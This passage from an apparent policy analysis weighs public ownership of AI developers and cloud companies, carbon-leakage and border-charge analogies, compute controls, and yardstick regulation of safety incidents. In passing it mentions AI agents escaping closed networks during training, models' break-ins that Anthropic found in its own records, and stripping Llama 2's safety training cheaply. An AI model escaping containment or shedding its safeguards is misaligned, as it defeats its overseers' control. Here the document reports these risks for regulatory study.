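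The results of a trial could also mislead legislators about how much a law would reduce sales. In the same market, an owned firm that adopts the measure alone sells 12 units instead of 20, a fall of 40%. If a law covers all four firms, each sells 18, a fall of 10%. Most of the loss in the trial comes from customers who switch to rivals without the measure, an advantage those rivals would lose under the law. A firm that reported its trial losses as the effect of the law would make that effect look four times as large as it was. Foreign competition would reduce this difference, and border charges are one possible response.

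Congress could shorten the wait by putting the second step into law in advance. For example, it could require the regulator to propose a common rule within six months whenever an independent evaluator found that a test at the owned firm had caught dangerous behaviour at a reasonable cost. The regulator would still consult the other developers and could decide against the rule, but it would have to give reasons.

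Ball's proposal offers a voluntary second step. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. An owned firm could help develop the standard, and its rivals would have a financial reason to adopt it. But victims of misuse could no longer sue the certified developer, a defendant that could afford to pay them. A developer that thought such lawsuits unlikely could also choose not to seek certification.

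### When the regulator is also a shareholder

In a combined design, the state is both owner and regulator, and these roles can conflict. Earlier objections concerned a regulator that goes easy on the state's own company. The state could also write a rule that its own company already meets and its rivals do not. For example, if the law required the owned firm's particular network filter, every other developer would have to rebuild its systems while the owned firm carried on selling.

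The June order shows how suspicious it could look when a government restricts a rival of a company it partly owns. Tom's Hardware reported the talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI the day after Anthropic regained the use of its models. Suppose the government had already held that stake, worth about $42.6 billion, when its order took the two most advanced models of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, off the market. A 2% rise in OpenAI's value would have added about $850 million to the value of the stake. Few people at Anthropic would have believed that the officials who signed the letter had never thought about the money, even if that were true.

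Governments already favour particular companies because of jobs, donations or national pride, and companies also write rules for themselves, as Zuckerberg's part in the accord suggests. Adding a financial interest could still do harm. To guard against this, the state can write rules that specify a result, for example that agents must fail to escape in a thousand attempts, and let each developer decide how to achieve it. It can also have the same outside auditor test the owned firm and its rivals, and publish all the results.

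Regulators that belong to a different government are more independent still. If the federal government owned part of OpenAI, neither Illinois nor the European Commission would gain from a rise in the value of that stake, and both could still demand audits or test results from the company. Congress could pass a law overriding the Illinois rules, but a federal owner that wanted rivals to trust its standards would have good reason to leave state regulators free to check its own firm.

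## What carbon leakage and border charges suggest for AI

Even a law that covers every domestic developer leaves foreign ones free to do what it forbids. The European Union (EU) has had the same problem in climate policy since 2005, when it started its emissions trading system. EU power stations and many factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, while many of their foreign competitors pay little or nothing. Economists have tried to measure how much of the EU's reduction in emissions is offset by increases abroad, and in 2026 the EU began to charge for the carbon in some imports.

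### How emissions leak

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, describe several channels. The most familiar is lost market share. Permits make European steel more expensive, so customers buy steel elsewhere, and in time companies build their new furnaces elsewhere. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices can also fall, which leads other countries to burn more. But cleaner methods developed in Europe can lower emissions abroad if foreign factories adopt them.

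An AI firm with a public owner can lose customers and investors in much the same way, and other firms can adopt its safety tests as they would a cleaner furnace. The closest counterpart to fuel is the supply of advanced chips. Chen and colleagues also describe internal leakage, where a rule covers only some of the firms in an industry. In climate policy this usually results from a badly designed rule, but a public owner with shares in one laboratory faces it from the start.

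Leakage through fuel markets gets less public attention than leakage through lost factories, but it may matter more. In Böhringer and Rosendahl's *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (2026), simulations of EU policy show more leakage through fuel markets than through lost market share, unless fuel producers respond strongly to prices and fuel users respond weakly.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for chips. Suppose an owned firm cancels an order, the price of chips falls and other developers buy more. The share of the cancelled chips that ends up with them is

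*L* = *σd* ÷ (*σd* + *e*)

where *σ* is the other developers' share of all chip purchases, *d* is the percentage by which their purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and *e* is the percentage by which production falls. Let *σ* be 80% and *d* be 1. If manufacturers cut production by 1% for each 1% fall in price, leakage is 44%. If they cut it by 4%, leakage is 17%. But if factories run at full capacity whatever the price, as they probably would in the short run, *e* is zero and rivals get every cancelled chip.

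### What the simulations predict

Most estimates of leakage come from computer models of the world economy. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) compared several such models using the same data and policy, in which a group of developed countries reduced world emissions by 10%. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, averaging 12%.

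They then added a border charge on imports and a matching refund on exports. Average leakage fell by a third, to 8%. The charge did more for the industries it protected, whose output in the countries with the policy fell by 1% instead of 2.8%.

Other simulations give a much wider range of leakage rates, from −8% (a positive spillover) to 90%, with an average of 27% across the 25 studies Chen and colleagues examined. *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited* (Böhringer, Dube and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation in estimates of border charges to different assumptions, including those about how the charge works and how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. A single leakage rate from this literature would therefore be weak evidence about AI.

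The findings on coverage look more useful for AI. According to Chen and colleagues, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the predicted leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points, while border charges and similar measures lower it by about 9 points. They also cite a simulation in which leakage through lost market share fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort. In the four-firm AI market used earlier, leakage also falls as the owner covers more firms. Covering one large rival may reduce leakage more than imposing a charge on every firm outside.

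### What happened in Europe

Studies of actual trade have often found less leakage than the simulations predicted. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated the carbon in traded goods and checked whether permit costs had changed trade flows. They found no evidence of leakage.

One reason is that the policy cost companies very little at first. The study covered 2004 to 2011, and Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025) point out in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* that the system did not really constrain emissions before the 2010s. Governments also gave factories many of their permits free. A steelworks that gets most of its permits free has little reason to move, especially if closing means losing them. Trade figures also miss leakage through fuel prices, because a foreign power station that burns more cheap coal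 may export nothing.

Later data look different. Coster and colleagues compared French manufacturers' imports of products that the EU system regulates with their imports of other products. For the average manufacturer, the share of regulated imports that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34%, and the effect became statistically significant only from 2013. These percentages describe where firms bought their materials, so they are not leakage rates. Coster and colleagues also cite research that found no change in imports by the French firms that had to hold permits themselves. Chen and colleagues describe the findings on trade in goods as mixed, but they found clearer signs that companies had moved investment, both in Europe and in China's regional emissions trading trials.

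A public owner could easily misread early results of this kind. If it first required only a cheap test and no customers switched to other developers, it would have learned little about the effects of a six-month pause. AI leakage could also appear much sooner than it did in steel, because a software company can change model suppliers faster than a manufacturer can find and approve a new steelworks.

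### How the EU charges for carbon at the border

A border carbon adjustment is a fee on imports based on the emissions from producing them. The fee usually reflects what domestic producers pay under climate policy, according to *Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026), a guide from the American climate think tank C2ES. The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), took full effect on 1 January 2026, after a period in which importers only had to report. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers owe nothing on the goods other than electricity and hydrogen if they bring in less than 50 tonnes of them in total a year (SteelOrbis, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027*, 2026).

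The importer first works out the embedded emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases that producers released in making the goods and some of their ingredients. These are hard to measure, so the EU also accepts default values, as Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues note in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*. The importer must hand over one certificate per tonne of emissions. For 2026, the European Commission sets the certificate price each quarter from the average price at the EU's permit auctions. It was €75.36 in the first quarter, according to Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026).

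Importers can deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad from the EU's border charge. According to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, the deduction covers only what the producer paid after free permits and refunds, and an independent certifier must check the amount unless the importer uses the Commission's standard figure.

Suppose a company imported 1,000 tonnes of steel in the first quarter of 2026. The carbon price in the steelworks' home country was €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but the steelworks received free permits for half its emissions, so it paid an average of €10 per tonne.

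| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 1,000 tonnes of steel × 2 tonnes each | 2,000 tonnes |
| Cost before deductions | 2,000 × €75.36 | €150,720 |
| Carbon price paid abroad | 2,000 × €10 | −€20,000 |
| Amount due | | €130,720 |

If the importer had no reliable data and the default value was 2.6 tonnes, the cost before deductions would be €195,936. The difference of about €45,000 gives a cleaner-than-average steelworks a reason to measure its emissions. If the foreign government raised its own carbon price to the EU's level and stopped giving out free permits, it would collect the whole €150,720 itself.

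The importer would owe much less than the table shows, because European steelmakers still receive free permits and the EU reduces the charge to match. If those permits covered 1.6 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, the importer would pay for only 0.4, or €30,144 before the foreign deduction. The EU is phasing out the free permits and phasing in the charge between 2026 and 2034, according to the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026). Certificate sales don't start until February 2027, as Fastmarkets reported in *European Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price* (2026), so nobody has paid for one yet and it is too early to judge the mechanism by its results.

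The EU is already closing loopholes in its carbon border charge. A foreign manufacturer could avoid the charge by turning its steel into screws before shipping it. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 lightly processed products from 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. The deal also tackles "resource shuffling", in which a company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one lowers its European bill without cutting its emissions by sending the clean steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

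In a simulation by Coster and colleagues, a carbon price of €100 a tonne lowered the emissions from producing French firms' materials by 0.42%. Adding a border charge at the same rate lowered them by 3.07% and more than reversed the leakage. This looks far better than the modest effect in the 2012 comparison, but the simulation left out fuel markets. A border charge can stop customers from switching to untaxed steel, but it does much less to stop buyers elsewhere from burning more coal when coal gets cheaper. Similarly, a border charge on AI models would not stop a rival from buying the chips from the owned firm's cancelled orders.

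### An AI version of the border charge

The same steps could apply to an AI model, though none of the sources on carbon proposes this. The table gives one possible design.

| Question | Steel | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the authority measure? | Greenhouse gases from production | Results of set tests, security of the weights, safety during training |
| What if there is no evidence? | It uses a default value | It treats the model as having failed |
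| Who checks? | Accredited verifiers | Independent evaluators with access to the model and the training records |
| Who is responsible? | The importer | The seller, or a large business customer |
| What counts as a credit? | A carbon price paid abroad | An equivalent test that another government supervised |
| What does a poor result lead to? | A higher charge | A fee, or no access to the market |

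Measurement would be the hardest part. Nobody can tell from a steel beam how much carbon its maker released, and it is similarly hard to tell from a finished AI model how safely it was developed. Evaluators can test whether the model helps with hacking, but they would need the developer's records to check whether the developer guarded the weights or let agents escape during training. A Chinese laboratory could hardly open those records to foreign inspectors without Beijing's consent. Testing an open-weight model's abilities is easier, since anyone can download it.

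Treating an untested model as if it had failed would give its developer a reason to cooperate, just as a high default emissions value does for steelmakers. The rule would have to allow for small developers, whose models might be harmless but who might be unable to afford an evaluator. An exemption like the EU's 50-tonne limit could help, provided it depended on the model's capabilities as well as sales.

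#### Where the border is

Officials can stop steel at a port, but an answer from a model in Shanghai reaches a customer in Chicago without a customs declaration. The sale still leaves an invoice, so the authority could make the foreign developer responsible for paying the charge. The EU plans a similar rule for covered goods that foreign sellers send directly to consumers. From July 2028, the seller will have to provide the certificates instead of the buyer, even for tiny orders. This approach would work for a developer that wants to keep its American customers. If the developer ignored the rule, the authority could hold its large business customers responsible instead.

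A charge based on sales would be zero for a model that is free to download. The authority could still make companies in its own country prove that a model had passed the tests before they hosted it or sold access to it. That would keep an untested model out of most banks and hospitals, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a copy from a foreign website.

#### A charge or an access condition

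The EU can base its carbon charge on the price of its own permits, but AI safety has no market price. The nearest substitute is the cost that the safety rule imposes on domestic developers. To see how a charge based on that cost might work, suppose two firms in the four-firm market are domestic and must adopt the safety measure, which adds 10 to the cost of each unit and halves its risk. The other two are foreign, and all four sell only in the domestic market.

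| Policy towards foreign firms | Sales of each domestic firm | Sales of each foreign firm | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 14 | 24 | 62 |
| Charge of 10 per unit | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Slightly higher charge, waived for firms that adopt the measure | 18 | 18 | 36 |

The flat charge wins back customers for domestic firms but leaves every foreign unit as dangerous as before. The waiver more than triples the reduction in risk because it makes adopting the measure cheaper than paying the charge. Christoph Böhringer of the University of Oldenburg similarly argued that a uniform industry-wide carbon charge gives no foreign company a direct reason to cut its own emissions. An AI charge should therefore depend on what each developer does rather than its country of origin.

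Instead of charging a fee, the authority could refuse access to any model that had not passed, which is roughly how the EU's AI Act works. How well either method works depends on the size of the market. A carbon charge grows with each tonne of steel, but much of the cost of AI safety, such as the cost of a three-month delay, is the same whether the developer has a thousand customers in the country or a hundred million. A foreign laboratory that would lose $1 billion from the delay and earn only $600 million in the regulated market would stay out.

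Resource shuffling could be easier in AI than in steel. A steelmaker needs two furnaces to make clean and dirty steel, but a developer could sell a model with strong safeguards in one country and switch them off in another at almost no cost. A test would prevent this only if it covered the developer's conduct everywhere, which foreign governments would probably resent. But if the safety measure is part of training, every customer worldwide benefits. An authority that wants to reduce risk abroad should therefore concentrate on training and on the security of the weights.

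Credit for tests done abroad would give other governments a reason to run their own tests. The authority would have to check what was actually done, as the EU does when it subtracts free permits. The authority should give no credit for a certificate from a foreign evaluator who never had access to the model.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, and the damage adds up. If a border charge cuts leakage from 12% to 8%, global emissions fall by an extra 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes saved at home. The same reasoning works for AI fraud, but not for weakest-link harms, where an authority that kept out nine dangerous models and missed the tenth might have achieved very little.

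This also weakens the case for charging AI developers for harm. A steelmaker that pays for its emissions and keeps emitting may be doing nothing wrong if the charge reflects the damage, but no fee would make it acceptable to release a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Charges suit harms that are small, frequent and additive. For other harms, an authority would need requirements that developers cannot pay to avoid.

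The export refund in the 2012 comparison has no sensible AI equivalent either. It returned the carbon cost to companies that sold abroad so they could compete there. An AI version would exempt an owned firm from safety testing whenever its customers were foreign, even though those customers could use the untested model against people in the owner's country.

Border measures are better at stopping careless foreign developers from taking customers than at protecting the public from them, because a dangerous model can harm a country that never imported it. A gang running an untested model on its own computers can attack an American hospital even if no American company is allowed to buy that model. Carbon border charges have the same weakness up to a point, since the EU does not charge for emissions from Chinese steel used in China, which also warm Europe. But the emissions from one uncharged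 shipment make almost no difference to the climate, whereas one model that escapes the border measures could do most of the harm the policy was meant to prevent.

Foreign governments may also retaliate. In the 2012 comparison, countries with the climate policy bore three times the economic losses of other countries when there was no border charge. Adding the charge made the losses equal. Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri thought this shift in losses might push other countries to cooperate, or might start a trade war. An AI charge aimed mainly at Chinese laboratories would carry the same risk and could make talks about joint restraint harder.

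Owning shares in a developer does not give a public fund the power to levy a charge or close a market. The fund could tell its own firm not to build products on an untested foreign model, but it would need the government to impose that rule on anyone else. Before charging foreign developers, the government would also need a domestic testing rule, because it could not fairly charge Moonshot AI for skipping a test that a California laboratory outside the fund's ownership was free to skip. A border charge can therefore supplement a law that covers every domestic developer, but it cannot make up for owning only one of them.

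If the government owned the domestic firms, it would profit from the charge. In the four-firm market, a flat charge of 10 raises each domestic firm's profit before fixed costs by 65%, from 196 to 324. Ministers would therefore have a reason to impose the charge even if the foreign models were perfectly safe.

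## Publicly owned compute as a way to reach unowned developers

Border charges affect only developers that want customers in the country. A developer that sells nothing there may still rent computers there, usually from a cloud company. A public owner that controlled the cloud company could set conditions for developers in which it has no shares.

### From chips to a training run

Nvidia and a few competitors design the chips used to train AI models, and specialised factories make them. A cloud company or a developer then installs tens of thousands of these chips in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them together. A laboratory without its own data centre rents chips under contract and trains its model on them remotely.

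Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large data centres are hard to hide, their operators can keep people out, and chips and hours of use are easy to count. Several steps in the supply chain also involve only a few companies.

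Controlling a cloud company is probably more useful than controlling a chip designer. A designer can refuse to sell chips, but it has little influence over those a customer already owns. A cloud company keeps its chips and can stop a customer from using them. If a publicly owned laboratory gave up 100,000 rented chips to slow down, a publicly owned cloud company could keep them away from careless rivals, whereas an ordinary one would rent them to the next customer.

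### Conditions a cloud company could set

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies to banks, which must check who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. The paper assesses what cloud companies could do with the technology of the time.

| Condition | How the cloud company could enforce it | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers prove who they are | Identity checks | Probably |
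| Customers report large training runs | Comparing the reports with records of chip use | Yes, for most large runs |
| Customers' models are safe from theft | Guards, firewalls and separation between customers | Against opportunists, but not against well-equipped experts |
| Customers run a particular safety test | Inspecting their code or data | Not without that access |
| Customers who break the rules lose service | Closing their accounts | Yes |

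Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves 30% of that maximum. The laboratory could therefore perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ after 39 days. The cloud company could estimate this total from the bill without reading the laboratory's code.

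No one could tell from the bill whether the laboratory had trained one large model or several small ones, though Heim and colleagues think that data on how the chips were working could usually show which. A laboratory could also divide the work equally among three cloud companies. Each would see fewer than 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, so they would have to compare records.

Safety tests are harder for the cloud company to check, but it could require a certificate from an independent evaluator. "Confidential computing" might eventually let a laboratory prove that it had run a test without revealing its code or data, but Heim and colleagues say this needs more research.

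A publicly owned cloud company could also offer a discount to customers that accept its conditions. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A 5% discount would have been worth $340 million. That might persuade a laboratory to accept an outside test, but probably not a long delay.

### What governments have adopted

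The United States came closest to such a system with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told companies to report computing clusters equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s or more, by the measure used above. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and cloud companies were to report foreign customers who carried out runs of that size. Heim and colleagues pointed out that nobody was responsible for checking the domestic developers' reports, and suggested that cloud companies could do it.

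The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in early 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order had been the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, regulates developers but does not impose these duties on cloud companies. It also provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

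### Which laboratories rent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Likely range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
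| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, yet they use almost half of the total. An owner of the cloud companies that supply them could therefore set conditions for two of the three largest users without holding a share in either. It would have much less influence over the other three, whose chips mostly belong to their own corporate groups. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, since both would gain from a false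 report.

Cutting off a laboratory's largest site might delay it by only a few months. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of Anthropic's compute. Without it, Anthropic would have had about 720,000, more than three times its total a year earlier. If Anthropic's compute grew at a steady rate during 2025, it had passed that level only three and a half months before the end of the year. The delay could be longer, because Anthropic would have to adapt software written for Amazon's Trainium chips and other cloud companies might have no spare capacity.

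Existing contracts would also limit the owner. A laboratory with several years left on its contract could sue if the cloud company added new conditions, so the owner might have to apply them only to new capacity. If the laboratory kept growing quickly, those conditions would soon cover much of its compute. Almost four fifths of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had been added during the year. But laboratories often sign contracts well before the chips are ready, so the old terms may already cover much of next year's capacity.

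Buying enough cloud companies to cover the market would be extremely expensive. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave is much smaller but supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so controlling it would give a public owner some influence over three of the five developers. But its founders had shares with ten votes each when it listed in 2025, and its customers could move to a larger competitor if they disliked the public owner's conditions.

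### Computers that governments already own

Governments once owned most of the largest AI computers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. The most powerful public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The performance of the leading company systems was also growing faster, by 2.7 times a year compared with 1.9 times for public ones.

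The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. If governments publicise their machines more than companies do, the true public share is lower than the data show. Epoch AI's 2026 figures do not separate public from private ownership. They show that "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support, made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. However, Epoch AI found that companies appeared to own most of these projects.

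National research facilities are much too small to give their owners influence over frontier laboratories. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, and would need about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Germany's Jupiter, which hosts one of the EU's "AI factories", has about 24,000 similar chips and would need more than five months to do the same. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot that distributes computing time from government agencies and companies.

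All three mainly serve researchers, and the EU's AI factories also give start-ups and small companies free access. Their operators could ask users to publish safety results or protect powerful models from theft. Such requests might influence a start-up that later becomes a frontier developer, but OpenAI did not need such a machine because it was already using about 70 times as much compute as Jupiter provides.

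### Data centres and chips in the Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Sanders's bill to take half of every large AI company would also give the public half of the companies that supply compute. The bill covers any data centre used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any that can draw more than 20 megawatts if it has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. It also covers chips, networking equipment and data storage meant for AI. Because the bill refers to activities "related to" these things, a company that builds or leases data centres might also owe shares.

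The Treasury could gain more control over OpenAI's and Anthropic's suppliers than over the two laboratories, where it might not get a board majority. Amazon and Microsoft would have to move their AI data centres into separate companies with many small shareholders, and the Treasury could probably elect those companies' boards with half of the votes.

A laboratory that owed the public no shares might still depend on a supplier partly owned by the public. Safe Superintelligence could remain outside the bill for years if it sold no products, but it would still need chips, and the public would own half of most large American cloud companies. The same would apply to a European start-up that rented computing power from Amazon.

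The bill's separation rule would leave one conflict of interest in place. Data centres, chips and models all count as AI businesses, so Google could put its Gemini models and AI data centres into the same new company, and Anthropic would still rent chips from a competitor.

The bill's ban on coordinating competitors would also apply to cloud companies. Using the same identity checks at each company would probably be acceptable, but if the public's directors at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all refused to serve the same laboratory, the laboratory could sue them for organising a boycott. If only one company refused, the laboratory could go to another.

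The bill's reporting rule for buyers of AI products and services could also help officials find large users of compute. A business that spent more than $32 million on these in 2026, a threshold that rises with inflation, would have to name its suppliers and say how much it had paid them. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million in early 2024, so a laboratory planning such a run would be well above the threshold. But officials could not tell from the reports what the laboratory had trained, and tax secrecy rules might keep the reports from a safety regulator.

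### How laboratories could avoid the conditions

A developer could rent compute from a cloud company in another country. About 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' data was in the United States and 15% in China. American companies also own data centres abroad, so a public owner could reach some foreign capacity through them. But Chinese developers can use Huawei chips or rent from Chinese cloud companies. Heim and colleagues think such a system needs support from many countries to succeed.

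A laboratory with enough money could build its own data centre. The hardware in Colossus, including its 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing all the computing hardware OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost about $61 billion, excluding land and power supply. That would be too expensive for most laboratories, but harsh enough conditions could make it worthwhile for the largest. Anthropic was already planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

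Owning a chip designer would also leave gaps. Nvidia dominates the market, but according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google gets about three quarters of its compute from chips it designed. A public owner of Nvidia would therefore have little influence over Google DeepMind, and Anthropic could do more of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips.

More efficient training gradually makes control of compute less effective, as it does the compute thresholds in laws. Sastry and colleagues point out that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute, so an owner could keep its influence over the leading developers while losing it over developers a year or two behind. They also mention methods for spreading one training run over several smaller data centres, which would make large runs harder to notice.

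Some dangerous systems may never need a large data centre. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 with fewer than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, and a specialised model of similar size could conceivably help someone design a pathogen. Control of compute also does little about models that anyone can download. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and less than $200. A publicly owned cloud company could refuse to host the altered model, but people could still run it without a cloud company.

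The owner would thus gain time to prepare defences more than lasting control.

### The danger of a public monopoly

The more cloud companies a public owner controlled, the harder it would be for a laboratory to switch providers to escape the owner's conditions or abuses of its power. A government that controlled nearly all the compute could refuse service to its critics or reserve the best chips for a company in which it held shares.

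Sastry and colleagues favour some control over compute but take this objection seriously. They warn that companies could capture the controlling body and that governments have used centralised power to suppress dissent. Hackers could also target a system for switching off computers remotely.

Such a monopoly might not require the government to buy anything. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, might let the president direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is uncertain whether the government could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

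A public owner would also learn its tenants' secrets. If the government owned part of OpenAI and controlled Amazon's data centres, it could find out when Anthropic had begun an unusually large training run. Even if nobody told OpenAI, Anthropic might rent elsewhere to be safe. Amazon could reduce this problem by keeping its records from the government and reporting only suspected violations to an independent regulator.

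Sastry and colleagues suggest several limits on the use of compute controls:

- They should apply only to computing on an industrial scale. In 2022 the chips in question made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so ordinary users need not be affected.
- Officials should collect as little private information as possible.
- Controls should be for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards.
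- Officials should review the thresholds at least once a year.
- The law should provide for public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts.

A government acting as a shareholder would avoid most of the legal protections in the last item, because a cloud company can usually change its terms or turn away a new customer without consulting anyone. The Sanders bill would make the commission publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but managers or directors decide whether to refuse a customer, so a refusal would not appear in that record. The commission would also have to report its directors' significant actions once a year, though it could not reveal the company's confidential information.

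Congress could close this gap by requiring a publicly owned cloud company to offer the same published terms to every laboratory and to give written reasons for any refusal. A refused laboratory could appeal to a court. In an emergency, the company could cut off service immediately, provided a judge reviewed the decision within days. These rules would make the owner slower and more predictable, which would give laboratories less reason to build data centres outside its control.

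## Publicly owned AI developers as yardsticks for private ones

A public cloud company can set conditions only for laboratories that rent from it, but a publicly owned AI developer might also influence laboratories with which it has no contract. Customers who distrust a careless private developer could switch to the public one, and a regulator could judge private developers by comparing them with it. The public developer can compete only if customers want to buy its model, but a regulator could use it for comparison even if it had hardly any customers, as long as it did similar work to the private developers and published its results.

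### Shleifer's rule

Economists worked out the theory of comparison for companies without competitors. If a regulator bases a water company's price on that company's own costs, the company has little reason to save money, because any saving leads to a lower price. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing the price on the costs of identical companies instead. In the simplest version, each company may charge the average cost of the others. Suppose three companies supply water to three similar towns:

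| Company | Cost per household | Allowed price | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | (100 + 110) ÷ 2 = $105 | +$15 |
| B | $100 | (90 + 110) ÷ 2 = $100 | $0 |
| C | $110 | (90 + 100) ÷ 2 = $95 | −$15 |

If C cuts its cost to $100, its allowed price stays at $95, so it keeps the whole saving and its loss falls to $5. A's allowed price falls to $100 and B's to $95, which gives them a reason to cut their costs too. If the companies are identical, they all end up with the same low cost, and the price just covers that cost.

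Shleifer noted that Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, already paid hospitals in a very similar way. It paid a set amount for each type of case, so a hospital that treated a patient for less kept the difference. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* gives more examples from electricity, water and telecommunications.

The rule works only if the companies are comparable. If C's town is on a hill and pumping is expensive, its loss isn't evidence of bad management. Shleifer showed that a regulator can correct for differences it can observe. The companies also must not collude. If all three let their costs rise to $130, each may charge $130 and none loses money. And the regulator has to act on the comparison, even if that means letting C lose money while a town depends on it for water.

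AI developers compete with one another, unlike Shleifer's water companies. Yang and Zentefis (2023) designed a yardstick for firms that compete. Their regulator asks each firm for its price, caps that price based on what its competitors charge, and adds taxes or subsidies. Competition between developers therefore does not rule out a yardstick, at least in theory.

### Comparing safety instead of cost

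A regulator could apply the same rule to safety incidents, such as an AI agent breaking out of a closed network. Suppose each developer is allowed the average number of incidents per million tasks at the other developers, and pays $10 million for each incident above that. If the only developers were two private ones with six incidents per million tasks each, neither would pay anything, however dangerous six incidents might be.

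Adding a public developer with two incidents lowers each private developer's allowance to (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4, so each owes $20 million. If one of them cuts its incidents to three, it pays nothing, while the other's allowance falls to 2.5 and its bill rises to $35 million. The public developer is useful here because its owner can stop it from becoming careless along with the others.

Suppose a regulator requires each developer to test a new model for at least as long as the others do on average. Two private developers test for 10 days and a public one for 90. Each private developer would have to test for 50 days in the first round, 70 in the next, then 80, and eventually about 90, so the public developer's choice would become the standard for everyone. That is good if the last 40 days of testing find dangerous faults, but bad if the public developer takes 90 days only because its staff work slowly.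 To tell which, the regulator would need to know what faults the developer found in the extra days.

Incident counts are also easy to distort. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only by searching its own records, and a developer that never searched could have reported none. The regulator would have to make every developer search equally thoroughly, perhaps through the outside audits that Illinois will require.

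Chance also affects the comparison when incidents are rare. If a developer averages four incidents a year and they occur independently, it will have fewer than two or more than six in about one year in five. A single year's figures could easily make a safe developer look worse than a careless one.

### When a public competitor lowers welfare

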